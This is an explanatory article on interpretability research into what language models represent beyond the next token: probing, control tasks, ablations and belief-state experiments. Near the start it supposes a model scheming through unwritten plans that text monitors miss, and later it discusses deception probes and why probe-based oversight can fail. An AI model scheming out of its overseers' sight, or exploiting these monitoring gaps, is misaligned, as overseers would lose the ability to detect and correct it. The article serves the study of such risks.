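# What language models represent beyond what next-token prediction needs

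## How language models are trained and what the next token requires

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it by running it over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting it so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Researchers who examine the internal states of trained models (the lists of numbers a model computes on the way to its prediction) have found a good deal beyond what helps predict the very next token.

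Some of the information that language models represent beyond what the next token requires is about words they will write later. Some is about the situation the text describes, such as the position of every piece on a board after a series of moves, including pieces that don't affect the next move. Models also represent properties of the prompt as a whole, or of an answer they have not yet begun to write.

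Representations beyond what the next token requires matter for safety because a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people who monitor its text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give this risk as a reason for their work in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) raise the hope that a model would be easier to understand if all its computation served the immediate next token.

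### From text to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it, and runs again on the longer text. Most English tokens are whole words, but the German word *Trägheit* ("inertia") is split into three tokens.

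The standard architecture for large models is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in an earlier draft of the same textbook. If each word in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" is one token, the transformer first turns each word into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, which also encodes the word's place in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector. The running total at one position is called the residual stream. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its residual stream has 16,384 entries per position and passes through 126 layers.

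A layer has two working parts. The feedforward network handles each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. In simplified form, the attention output at position *i* is a weighted sum over that position and the ones before it:

aᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from the residual stream at position *j*, and the weight αᵢⱼ depends on how well a "query" computed at *i* matches a "key" computed at *j*. A mask sets the weight of every later position to zero, since the model could otherwise look up the next word instead of predicting it. This makes the attention causal, meaning that each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. For example, the computation at "is" can use what the model computed earlier at "Texas". When a model generates text, the software usually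 stores the keys and value vectors of past tokens and reads them again for each new token, so what the model computed at "Texas" stays available for the rest of the text.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at each position by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 of them for Llama 3.1). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Attention does not carry this final vector to later positions, so any information in it that does not bear on the next token goes unused. Information from lower layers can still reach later positions through attention. Jurafsky and Martin describe a matching shift across layers, in which the residual stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the highest ones.

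### The loss is a sum over positions

Training needs a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For language models this is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

ℓᵢ = −log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

If "all" follows "So long and thanks for" and the model had given it 0.44, the loss at that position is 0.82 (with natural logarithms). Had the next word been "that", at 0.08, the loss would have been 2.53. During training the model always receives the true preceding text, whatever it predicted itself, so the computer can process all positions of a passage in parallel and collect all their losses at once. Training then changes the weights to reduce the total:

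L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

Jurafsky and Martin average the loss over the number of tokens, which doesn't change which model is best when the texts are of equal length. They also note that, by the chain rule of probability, the product of all the next-token probabilities in a text is the probability of the whole text. Minimising the summed loss therefore maximises the probability of entire texts, so the name "next-token prediction" accurately describes each output but is slightly misleading about what training optimises.

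Wu and colleagues note that the loss at position *i* depends on what the model computes at positions 1 to *i*, because attention gives access to all of them. This is the part of training that matters most for surplus content, because it means a computation at position *i* can affect ℓᵢ and every later loss. In a 64-token passage with a prediction at each token, the computation at position 10 can affect 55 losses, 54 of which are for tokens after the next one.

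Information that is useless at one position can thus reduce the total loss by improving the prediction at another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that retrieving the name Austin already at "Texas" raises the probability of "Austin" after "is" from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss at "is" falls from 0.69 to 0.11, and the total falls by the same amount, even though the prediction of "is" has not improved. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, works to reduce the total, so it would even make the prediction of "is" slightly worse if the total still fell.

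A model could retrieve the name only once it reaches "is", by attending to "capital" and "Texas" and computing the answer in the remaining layers. Retrieving it earlier helps when the later position has too few layers to do all the computation, or when the same result is useful for predicting several later tokens.

Jurafsky and Martin list four stages of training for current models. The first is pretraining on running text. The second, instruction tuning, uses the same next-token loss on instructions and good responses. Preference alignment then trains the model towards responses that people or other models chose over rejected ones, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and logic. The training signal in these last two stages concerns the response more than any one token. It is therefore most puzzling that models represent more than next-token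 prediction needs when they have been trained only on that task.

### Features and how researchers look for them

A claim that a model "represents Austin" must refer to something measurable. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) follows a common convention and defines a feature as a direction *w* in the residual stream at a given layer and position. The feature's strength on a particular text is the dot product ⟨w, r⟩ of this direction with the residual stream's state *r*, a single number that rises or falls with some property of the text.

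A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a language model's internal states. If it succeeds, the states contain that information, but the model may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change a state while the model is running, for instance by subtracting a feature, and compare the predictions with those from an unchanged run. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each state from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers then infer what each direction represents from the texts that activate it, so they don't have to name properties in advance.

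### What counts as needed

Rofin and colleagues call a feature "NTP-useless" (NTP stands for next-token prediction) if a model can predict the next token optimally without computing that feature. Their examples are game pieces that do not affect which moves are possible next, and surface properties of a text that do not affect how it continues.

The definition applies to a feature at a particular point in a text. Hanna and Ameisen give an example, as an illustration rather than a measurement, in which a model may represent Austin at the word "Texas". Removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" later, but the model can predict the next word, "is", without knowing the capital. The representation is therefore unneeded at "Texas" but very important one token later, at "is", when the next token is "Austin".

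A model may also use a feature that it doesn't need to predict the next token. If the Austin feature raised the probability of "is", it would still be unneeded, because another predictor could assign the same probability from the grammar alone.

Read literally, the definition would count almost nothing as needed, because an optimal predictor could in principle be a gigantic table that pairs every possible text with the right probabilities, and a table computes no intermediate features. Rofin and colleagues call their definition informal, and in practice they apply a narrower test. They trained a model on move sequences from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's, and counted an occupied square as needed if flipping its disc would change the set of legal next moves. A program generated the games by choosing at random among legal moves, so the right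 prediction depends only on which moves are legal. The test misses some cases, such as when two lines of discs each make the same move legal. Flipping a disc in one line then leaves the move legal, although it depends on at least one of the lines being intact.

The same what-if test works on sentences. If the capital of Texas were Dallas, "is" would be just as good a guess after "The capital of Texas", so that guess doesn't depend on the city. Hanna and Ameisen also use the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", where the likely continuation is "an accountant". If the continuation were "a bookkeeper" instead, the right next token would change from "an" to "a". Predicting the next token can therefore require a later word, so finding a later word inside a model does not by itself show that the model represents more than next-token prediction needs.

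In ordinary language, it is rarely as clear as in Othello whether a feature is needed to predict the next token. An optimal predictor has to get the whole distribution right, not just the most likely token, and a writer might be slightly more likely to add a comma and the city's name after "The capital of X" if X is an obscure country. Knowing the city would then give a little information about the next token. For most features of natural text, "unneeded" therefore has to mean that the feature makes no appreciable difference to the prediction.

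"Needed" can also mean needed for later tokens, and arguments about surplus content go wrong when they confuse these senses. After "The capital of Texas", a model needs to know that "capital" is singular to predict "is" rather than "are". It needs Austin only for a later token. Most of the surplus that researchers discuss is like Austin. A disc that cannot affect the next move in Othello may decide a move ten turns later, and the rhyme word of a line of verse matters when the line ends. Such content is surplus only when judged by the immediate next token, since it helps reduce the loss summed over all tokens.

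A model can learn to compute a feature even when later positions will probably not need it. Wu and colleagues built an artificial task on sequences of random numbers in which the correct output at each position is usually the current number. With a small probability *p*, it is instead a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number is therefore never useful at its own position. With *p* at 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten positions uses it is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent. The trained transformer computed it anyway. Training averages the loss over many texts, so a feature can lower that average even if most texts never use it.

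Finally, a feature may not help predict the next token or any later one. This is nearly impossible to prove, because some text could always make the feature useful. Whether "Texas" has an odd number of letters, for example, could matter in a text that goes on to discuss spelling. Researchers therefore measure how much features affect predictions. Rofin and colleagues did this as a filtering step, using a dictionary of 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each feature, they took texts that activate it strongly, set it to zero at the token where it peaked, and added up the changes in the model's predictions over the tokens that followed. They dropped the features whose average total fell below a small threshold, which left 14,565. The other 1,819, about 11 percent, had made almost no difference to any prediction in the window. That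 figure probably overestimates the share of features that serve no prediction, because the window was only ten tokens long and would miss an effect twenty tokens later.

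## Information that can be read, used or reported

A probe can easily find some features that make no measurable difference to a model's predictions. Saying that a model "represents" a fact can therefore mean any of four things. If a model has just processed "The capital of Texas", its state may contain the information that the capital is Austin, however scrambled. A simple probe may be able to read "Austin" from the state. The model may use the information, so that deleting it would change what the model writes. The model may also be able to report the information correctly when a user asks. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

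### Why presence is not enough

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that a language model's states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They analysed BERT, an early transformer from Google that fills in missing words. The proof uses mutual information, I(T; S), which measures how much knowing the sentence S reduces uncertainty about a property T. BERT computes its states R from S by a fixed procedure, which cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If different sentences always produce different states, the states also determine the sentence, so the inequality holds in the other direction too and the two quantities are equal.

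The same argument applies to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Trained weights can supply facts that the prompt omits, such as the capital of Texas, but a state can't contain more information about the world than the prompt and the weights supply together. A strong probe trained on enough labelled examples could recognise "Texas" in the state and supply "Austin" itself, even if the weights didn't.

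A more useful measure has to take into account how hard the information is to get at. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In the classical sense the messages contain the enemy's plans, but they are useless to a reader who cannot decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of allowed readers, which for present purposes are probes:

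H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that probe *f* assigns to the true value *y* given *x*, and H_V(Y) is the corresponding entropy for probes that receive no input. If V includes every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

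Suppose a state holds two random bits, and the property of interest is whether they differ. The bits determine the answer, so the mutual information between the state and the property is one bit. But the linear probe with the lowest average log loss gives each answer a probability of one half, so the linear V-information is zero. If a layer then computes whether the bits differ and adds the result to the state as a third number, the linear V-information rises to one bit.

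Wu and colleagues could tell from a linear probe that their transformer had computed the sines in their number task. The probe could not have computed the sines itself, because the correlation between an input number *x* and the quantity they probed for, sin(10*x*), is below 10⁻²⁰.

Pimentel and colleagues instead argued from their proof that researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train, because a weaker one merely underestimates the information. But every real probe is limited in what it can extract, as their own experiments show. They compared BERT's states with word vectors that ignore context, which in theory cannot hold more information about a word's part of speech than BERT's states do. Yet the estimate for BERT was slightly lower in six of eleven languages, because even their strong probes, with limited training data, failed to extract everything. Pimentel and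 colleagues themselves concluded that the field should work out what "ease of extraction" means.

"Represents" is therefore best taken to mean that a limited reader can extract the information. A linear probe is a natural choice of reader because a transformer's layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several sciences, adds that readable information may not count as represented if it never reaches other parts of the system, as with surplus information in a transformer's final vector.

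### Checks on what a probe has found

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether probes read a property from a model's representations or simply learn it themselves. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the representations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. With a selectivity of only 4.5 points, the second probe's high score on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo represents, because the probe can memorise almost any labelling.

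Control tasks remain a standard check, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them, but the selectivity scores they produce can mislead. Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

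A control task also rules out only the shortcut that its random labels imitate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper's control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than the control probes by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

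Another check is to probe an untrained copy of the model. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches. Their probes predicted the relation between two parts (parallel or tangent, for example) and whether the whole sketch had too few, enough or too many constraints. On the second task, the probes scored 0.718 to 0.739 on the trained models and 0.676 to 0.690 on models with random weights, so training contributed very little. It contributed far more, between 0.174 and 0.220, to the scores for relations between parts.

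Liang and colleagues also tried to predict the relations directly from the numbers in the sketches. A linear classifier reached only 0.372, but a stronger method, gradient-boosted trees, reached about 0.70, as good as the linear probes on the trained models. So the input already contained the relations, and the models had put them into a form that a linear probe could use.

A text baseline makes this kind of comparison for ordinary text. Simply subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can be unfair to the model, because the two may capture different things. A state might encode parts of speech only for ambiguous words, for example, and so score worse than a list of each word's usual part of speech. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the baseline's information to both probes. One probe receives the baseline B and the state φ, the other receives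 B and a row of zeros, and the difference is what the state adds:

Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

Measured by simple subtraction, usable information about parts of speech in ELMo appeared to fall from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the first and second contextual layers. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 bits. Most of the apparent loss was information already available from the word itself.

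If a text baseline predicts a property as well as a probe does, the model may still represent that property, since a strong enough reader of the text can always match the probe. The baseline's success matters more to someone who hopes the model's states will reveal something the text doesn't, such as an attribute of an answer the model has yet to write.

Probes can also succeed when a feature makes up only a small part of what a state encodes. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) checks for this by reversing the fit and predicting a model's activations from the features. In small transformers trained on random walks over a grid, three numbers, two for the walker's average movement so far and one for the time, explained 86 to 99 percent of the variance in the much higher-dimensional activations after the attention step. Probes could also read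 these numbers from recurrent networks, an older architecture that predicted the walks equally well, but the reverse fit was only partial because the activations encoded much else too. Showing that a model uses the features takes an intervention, even when the reverse fit is nearly perfect.

### A model that counts

Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has reached 6, a linear probe could predict from its state that 12 will come three numbers later, by reading the 6 and adding six. The model only needs to add two to the last number each time, so nothing in it has to represent 12 in advance.

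A text baseline would expose this, because anyone who knows that the last number is 6 can predict the 12 as well. A linear probe would still look selective against a control task, because it can add six much more easily than it can learn a random partner for every number.

Suppose a model is counting by twos, and researchers change its state at 6 to represent 10. The model would then write 12, 14 and 16, so every later number would differ. But the altered state might directly affect only the next number, with the model then adding two to each number it has written. To test this, the researchers could force the next number to be 8 while leaving the state altered. If the model then continued with 10 and 12, that would show that the altered state affects later numbers only through the next one.

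Something similar may happen when models reason in writing before they answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), an intervention greatly changed which answer the model was about to mention, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without the intervention. A probe that seems to read a model's final decision may therefore be reading the answer the model is about to mention. This evidence is tentative because the test was exploratory and followed a steering experiment that failed its quality check. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) also measures how well a model's states predict later events in a story separately from what happens to the story when researchers alter those states. To show planning, researchers would also need evidence that a representation of a later word shapes the words leading up to it.

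### Readable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One training set contained only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read tense from a network trained on this set with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on mixed tenses. Most of the accuracy above the 50 percent expected from guessing came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, respectively.

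They also trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. Probes could detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in networks with smaller states. These were small networks from before transformers became standard, but they show that a network can keep information that doesn't help with its training task.

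Removing a property from a model tests more directly whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. A probe could correctly tell whether a word begins a phrase in 85.1 percent of cases, against 59.3 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.00 to 94.21 percent. Deleting part-of-speech information reduced accuracy from 94.12 to 61.92 percent, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.65 percent.

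In that test, the word to be predicted was visible in BERT's input. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, as in BERT's training, deleting the information about phrase beginnings lowered BERT's score by 0.8 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by about 0.3, so BERT may have used the information slightly. It may also have used it in earlier layers. An intervention tests whether a model uses a feature at a particular place for a particular task, so a null result doesn't rule out use elsewhere in the model.

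Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in a larger model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a probe for whether a statement is true, using Google's Gemma 2 9B with instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's states into features, then ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to it. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists. Deleting features that ranked high on both flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. The difference was smaller when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with 12.2 percent flipped for features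 high on both lists and 8.5 percent for those high only on the probe's. A probe can therefore correctly read a property that influences the model while relying largely on features that contribute little to that influence.

### Readable but not reported

Liang and colleagues also asked their eight models to name the relations between parts of the sketches. The models scored between 0.028 and 0.344, while the probes scored 0.683 to 0.725 on the same pairs. Guessing evenly among the eight labels would score 0.125. The comparison favours the probes because they had trained on thousands of labelled pairs, while the models received no examples. Some of the gap may exist because the models hadn't learned how to apply the labels. Fine-tuning three of them on just 400 pairs improved their answers substantially.

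*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) looks for such a gap in yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, defined as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own answers. It sets a stricter standard for the probe, which must recover the answer that the evidence supports and give the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the causal direction. Control directions must stay at chance accuracy.

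A model's answer about its internal state counts as a report of that state only if changing the state changes the answer. A correct answer is not enough, because the model could have worked it out from the prompt.

### How much proof is enough

Some definitions of representation require a system to use the information it contains. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's definition, under which a system represents a property only if it uses information about that property to perform a given task. The paper objects that this ties each representation to one task, when a represented fact should help explain behaviour across many tasks.

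Whether a model uses the information in its states may not matter to an overseer. Ravichander and colleagues accept that probes can show what information a state makes available for other purposes, however it got there. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) probes the state at the last token of a programming request to predict whether the code will be correct. If such a prediction is reliable, a developer can act on it before the model has written any code, even if the model doesn't use the information. The developer needs to know that the probe works on new requests and that it predicts better than a guess from the request's text. A claim that the model plans its code would need evidence from an intervention.

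Information that a model doesn't use is still a risky basis for oversight, because the model's behaviour can change while a probe's reading of that information stays the same. Tiwari and colleagues found that deleting the features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the most answers but shifted the probe's reading by only 5 percent. Deleting the features that mattered only to the probe flipped far fewer answers but shifted its reading by 24 percent.

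## What predicts the next token and what predicts the whole future

Some information in a model's states doesn't help predict the next token but would help predict later ones. A belief state is a summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full past does, so it contains all such information. For artificial data, researchers can compute the belief state exactly and check how much of it a trained model represents.

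Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, call a vector *v* a belief state for the text x₁, …, xₜ if some procedure that receives only *v* can sample continuations with the correct probabilities:

P(xₜ₊₁, …, x_T | x₁, …, xₜ)

A next-token predictor needs only P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). A belief state determines the distribution over whole continuations, which includes the distribution of their first token. Often, though, the belief state can't be recovered from the next-token distribution alone.

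The full text so far also satisfies the definition, since it leaves nothing out. So the claim that a language model has a belief state is interesting only if that state is compact and is stored in one place, such as the residual stream at a single position.

### A small example

A hidden Markov model is a random machine with a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities, and an observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that repeats the pattern "0, 1, random bit". State S₀ always emits 0 and leads to S₁, which always emits 1 and leads to S_R. State S_R emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads back to S₀.

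An observer who knows how the machine works can keep a probability for each hidden state. This row of probabilities, η, is a belief state, because the machine's future depends on its past only through its current state. When a token *x* arrives, the observer updates the row:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine, when in state *i*, emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The symbol **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

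Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and the first token is 1. S₀ cannot emit a 1, but S₁ always does, so the 1/3 for S₁ moves to S_R. S_R emits a 1 half the time, so 1/6 moves to S₀. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a probability of 1/3 for S₀ and 2/3 for S_R. If the next token is 0, the 1/3 for S₀ moves to S₁, and half of the 2/3 for S_R moves to S₀. The observer now considers S₀ and S₁ equally likely.

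| Tokens so far | Belief (S₀, S₁, S_R) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for the token after that. Whatever distinguishes them is therefore an unneeded feature at that moment, like an Othello disc that cannot affect the next move.

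### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and a 64-number residual stream on tokens from such machines. One machine, Mess3, has three hidden states, each of which mostly emits its own token (A, B or C). A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. A linear regression from the final residual stream to the ideal beliefs reproduced this fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to only 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

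Mess3 cannot show that a model represents more than the next token requires. Calculated from the paper's probabilities, the chance that the next token is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the state that favours A. The same holds for B and C, so the next-token probabilities completely determine the belief. A model that computed only the next-token distribution would therefore contain the same fractal.

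A second machine, RRXOR, does separate what predicts the next token from what predicts the whole future. It repeatedly emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. Once an observer knows where in the cycle the machine is, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it helps determine the third. RRXOR has 36 belief states, and many share a next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of belief states as the transformer represented them. These distances closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

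The regression recovered the RRXOR beliefs only from all layers joined together, not from the final layer, where information about later tokens has no further use, or from any other single layer. This is weaker evidence for a ready-made summary, because no single step in a transformer reads all the layers of a position at once. A later position could still gather this information, since attention in each layer reads the states of earlier positions at that layer. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the model uses the beliefs it represents.

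Belief states for realistic data would be enormous. If a text involves several independent matters, the number of joint possibilities is the product of the possibilities for each. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers avoid this growth by keeping a separate belief about each matter. They ran five random processes side by side and turned each combination of outputs into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in a token revealed that it had five parts. A joint belief would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions contained 95 percent of the variation, compared with the 135 that a joint belief would have needed. The researchers also replaced some tokens with random ones, which ties the five beliefs together, so keeping them separate hurts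 prediction. The models' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps and expanded only later.

This makes it more plausible that a model has enough capacity to represent belief states for complicated data. It doesn't show that the model represents anything beyond what next-token prediction needs, because, as the paper notes, each process's belief corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of that process's next output.

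Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, looked for belief states in text closer to ordinary language. Google's Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its internal states in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the program kept the current direction with 95 percent probability and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents alone and compared its states with the beliefs of an ideal observer who had access to Gemma's probabilities. A linear regression from the best layer recovered these beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and picked the active direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the ideal observer.

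A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Jerpelea attributes the difference of 0.08 to the first model having learned the ring. The difference disappeared on the part of each document before the first switch, where the ring provides no information, which supports this explanation. But the active direction also changes the probabilities of the next token, so training on next-token prediction alone could lead a model to track it.

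The same problem affects beliefs that a large pretrained model forms while reading a prompt. Jerpelea describes a 2026 study by Sarfati and colleagues, who gave a pretrained model a series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model tracked the distribution's mean and variance and adapted when they changed. Predicting the next number requires both, so tracking them does not go beyond what next-token prediction needs. A full belief state would also include how certain the estimates are. An unusual number should shift the estimated mean considerably after five numbers, but hardly at all after five hundred. Comparing two prompts that lead to nearly the same prediction but differ in this certainty could test whether the model represents a belief state or only next-token probabilities.

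### A walker on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* uses data with such a separation. A walker starts at (0,0), takes 20 steps left, right, up or down, and must finish at a given point. A program chooses the walk at random from all the routes that meet these conditions. The walker's current position and step count together form a belief state, because the route to that position doesn't affect what can follow.

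In one version, the walker has to return to (0,0), and obstacles block (1,0), (−1,0), (3,0) and (−3,0). A walker at (0,0), (2,0) or (−2,0) is blocked on the left and right, so it can only go up or down, with equal probability. The next-step distribution is the same at all three points, but the futures differ. With four steps left, a walker who goes up from (2,0) must then go left, left and down to get back in time. A walker who goes up from (0,0) has five ways to finish, only one of which begins with a step to the left.

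In the study, transformers with one or two layers reached the lowest possible loss when trained on the first eight steps of such walks. After the first attention step, their states still reflected the walker's position, including the difference between (0,0) and (±2,0). The evidence is the reverse fit, in which position and time explain most of the variance in the states at that stage (R² of 0.86 to 0.99).

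The mechanism is simple enough to follow step by step. The attention weights are almost equal, so at step *t* the attention output is the average of what each of the *t* steps so far contributes. Each contribution is the sum of a vector for the direction of the step and a vector for its place in the sequence. The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so opposite steps cancel out. The output is therefore approximately

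b + A(xₜ/t, yₜ/t) + hₜ

where *b* is a constant, (xₜ, yₜ) is the walker's position, *A* is a fixed matrix and hₜ depends only on the number of steps. For a walker who has gone up, right, right and down, the average movement is (2/4, 0/4), or (0.5, 0). Going up, down, up and down gives (0, 0). The model thus distinguishes the two positions simply by averaging, and the same average discards the order of the steps, which is irrelevant to the future. To merge (0,0) with (2,0) and (−2,0), the model would have to do extra work. The study accordingly describes the compression as "almost for free" and the leftover position information as a minor residue.

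In the one-layer models, each position calculates its own average from the list of steps. No later position can read the average computed at (2,0), because the only attention step reads the earlier positions before it has added anything to them. So these models can't be keeping the position for later steps to use. The same weights calculate the average everywhere, including at points where the result makes no difference to the next step.

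The feedforward network then turns the position into a prediction, and much of the surplus information is lost. In the version with obstacles, a linear probe recovered position and time with an R² of 0.84 to 0.97 after attention, but only 0.08 to 0.75 after the feedforward network. States also became more specific to each task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between a one-layer model trained with obstacles and models trained without them fell from 0.82 after attention to 0.43 after the feedforward network.

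The study also included 60 recurrent networks, which read one step at a time and store all their information about the past in a single state. Probes could read the position from these states too, but when position and time were used to predict the states, they explained only 48 to 79 percent of the variance. A recurrent network needs to store the difference between (0,0) and (2,0) in its state because it would have no other way to recover it one step later.

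### Does good prediction require a belief state?

Shai and colleagues (2024) explain why a model trained only to predict the next token would learn about the whole future. A distinction that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one, and a model that discards the distinction will predict that later token less well. To reach the lowest possible loss, a model must therefore keep every distinction that affects any part of the future, which amounts to having a belief state.

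Such distinctions do eventually affect some next-token prediction. The probability of a continuation is the product of its next-token probabilities, so two pasts that differ in their possible continuations must differ in at least one next-token prediction. In the machine that repeats "0, 1, random bit", the histories 1, 0 and 0, 1 give the same next-token prediction. But if the next token is 0, the token after it must be 1 for the first history and 0 for the second.

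The argument also assumes that the model reaches the lowest possible loss. Small transformers can do this on artificial data, but no model does on natural language. Ignoring a distinction that rarely matters raises the loss only slightly. For realistic data, Shai and colleagues expect belief states to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could represent them only in compressed form.

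The weakest premise is that a distinction missing from the current state is lost. This is true of a recurrent network, and Shai and colleagues cite a proof that an optimal one must carry a belief state. But a transformer can look back at earlier tokens. After the tokens 0, 1 and 0, it can use the first two to work out where it is in the cycle, even if its state at the second token recorded only that the next bit was random. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". They hypothesize that the layers at each position must together contain the belief state, and treat the RRXOR result as support.

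That result shows that a transformer learned the belief states, but not that it had to. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly, though its states do not represent the beliefs linearly. The task therefore does not require the linear form that probes find, which comes from training.

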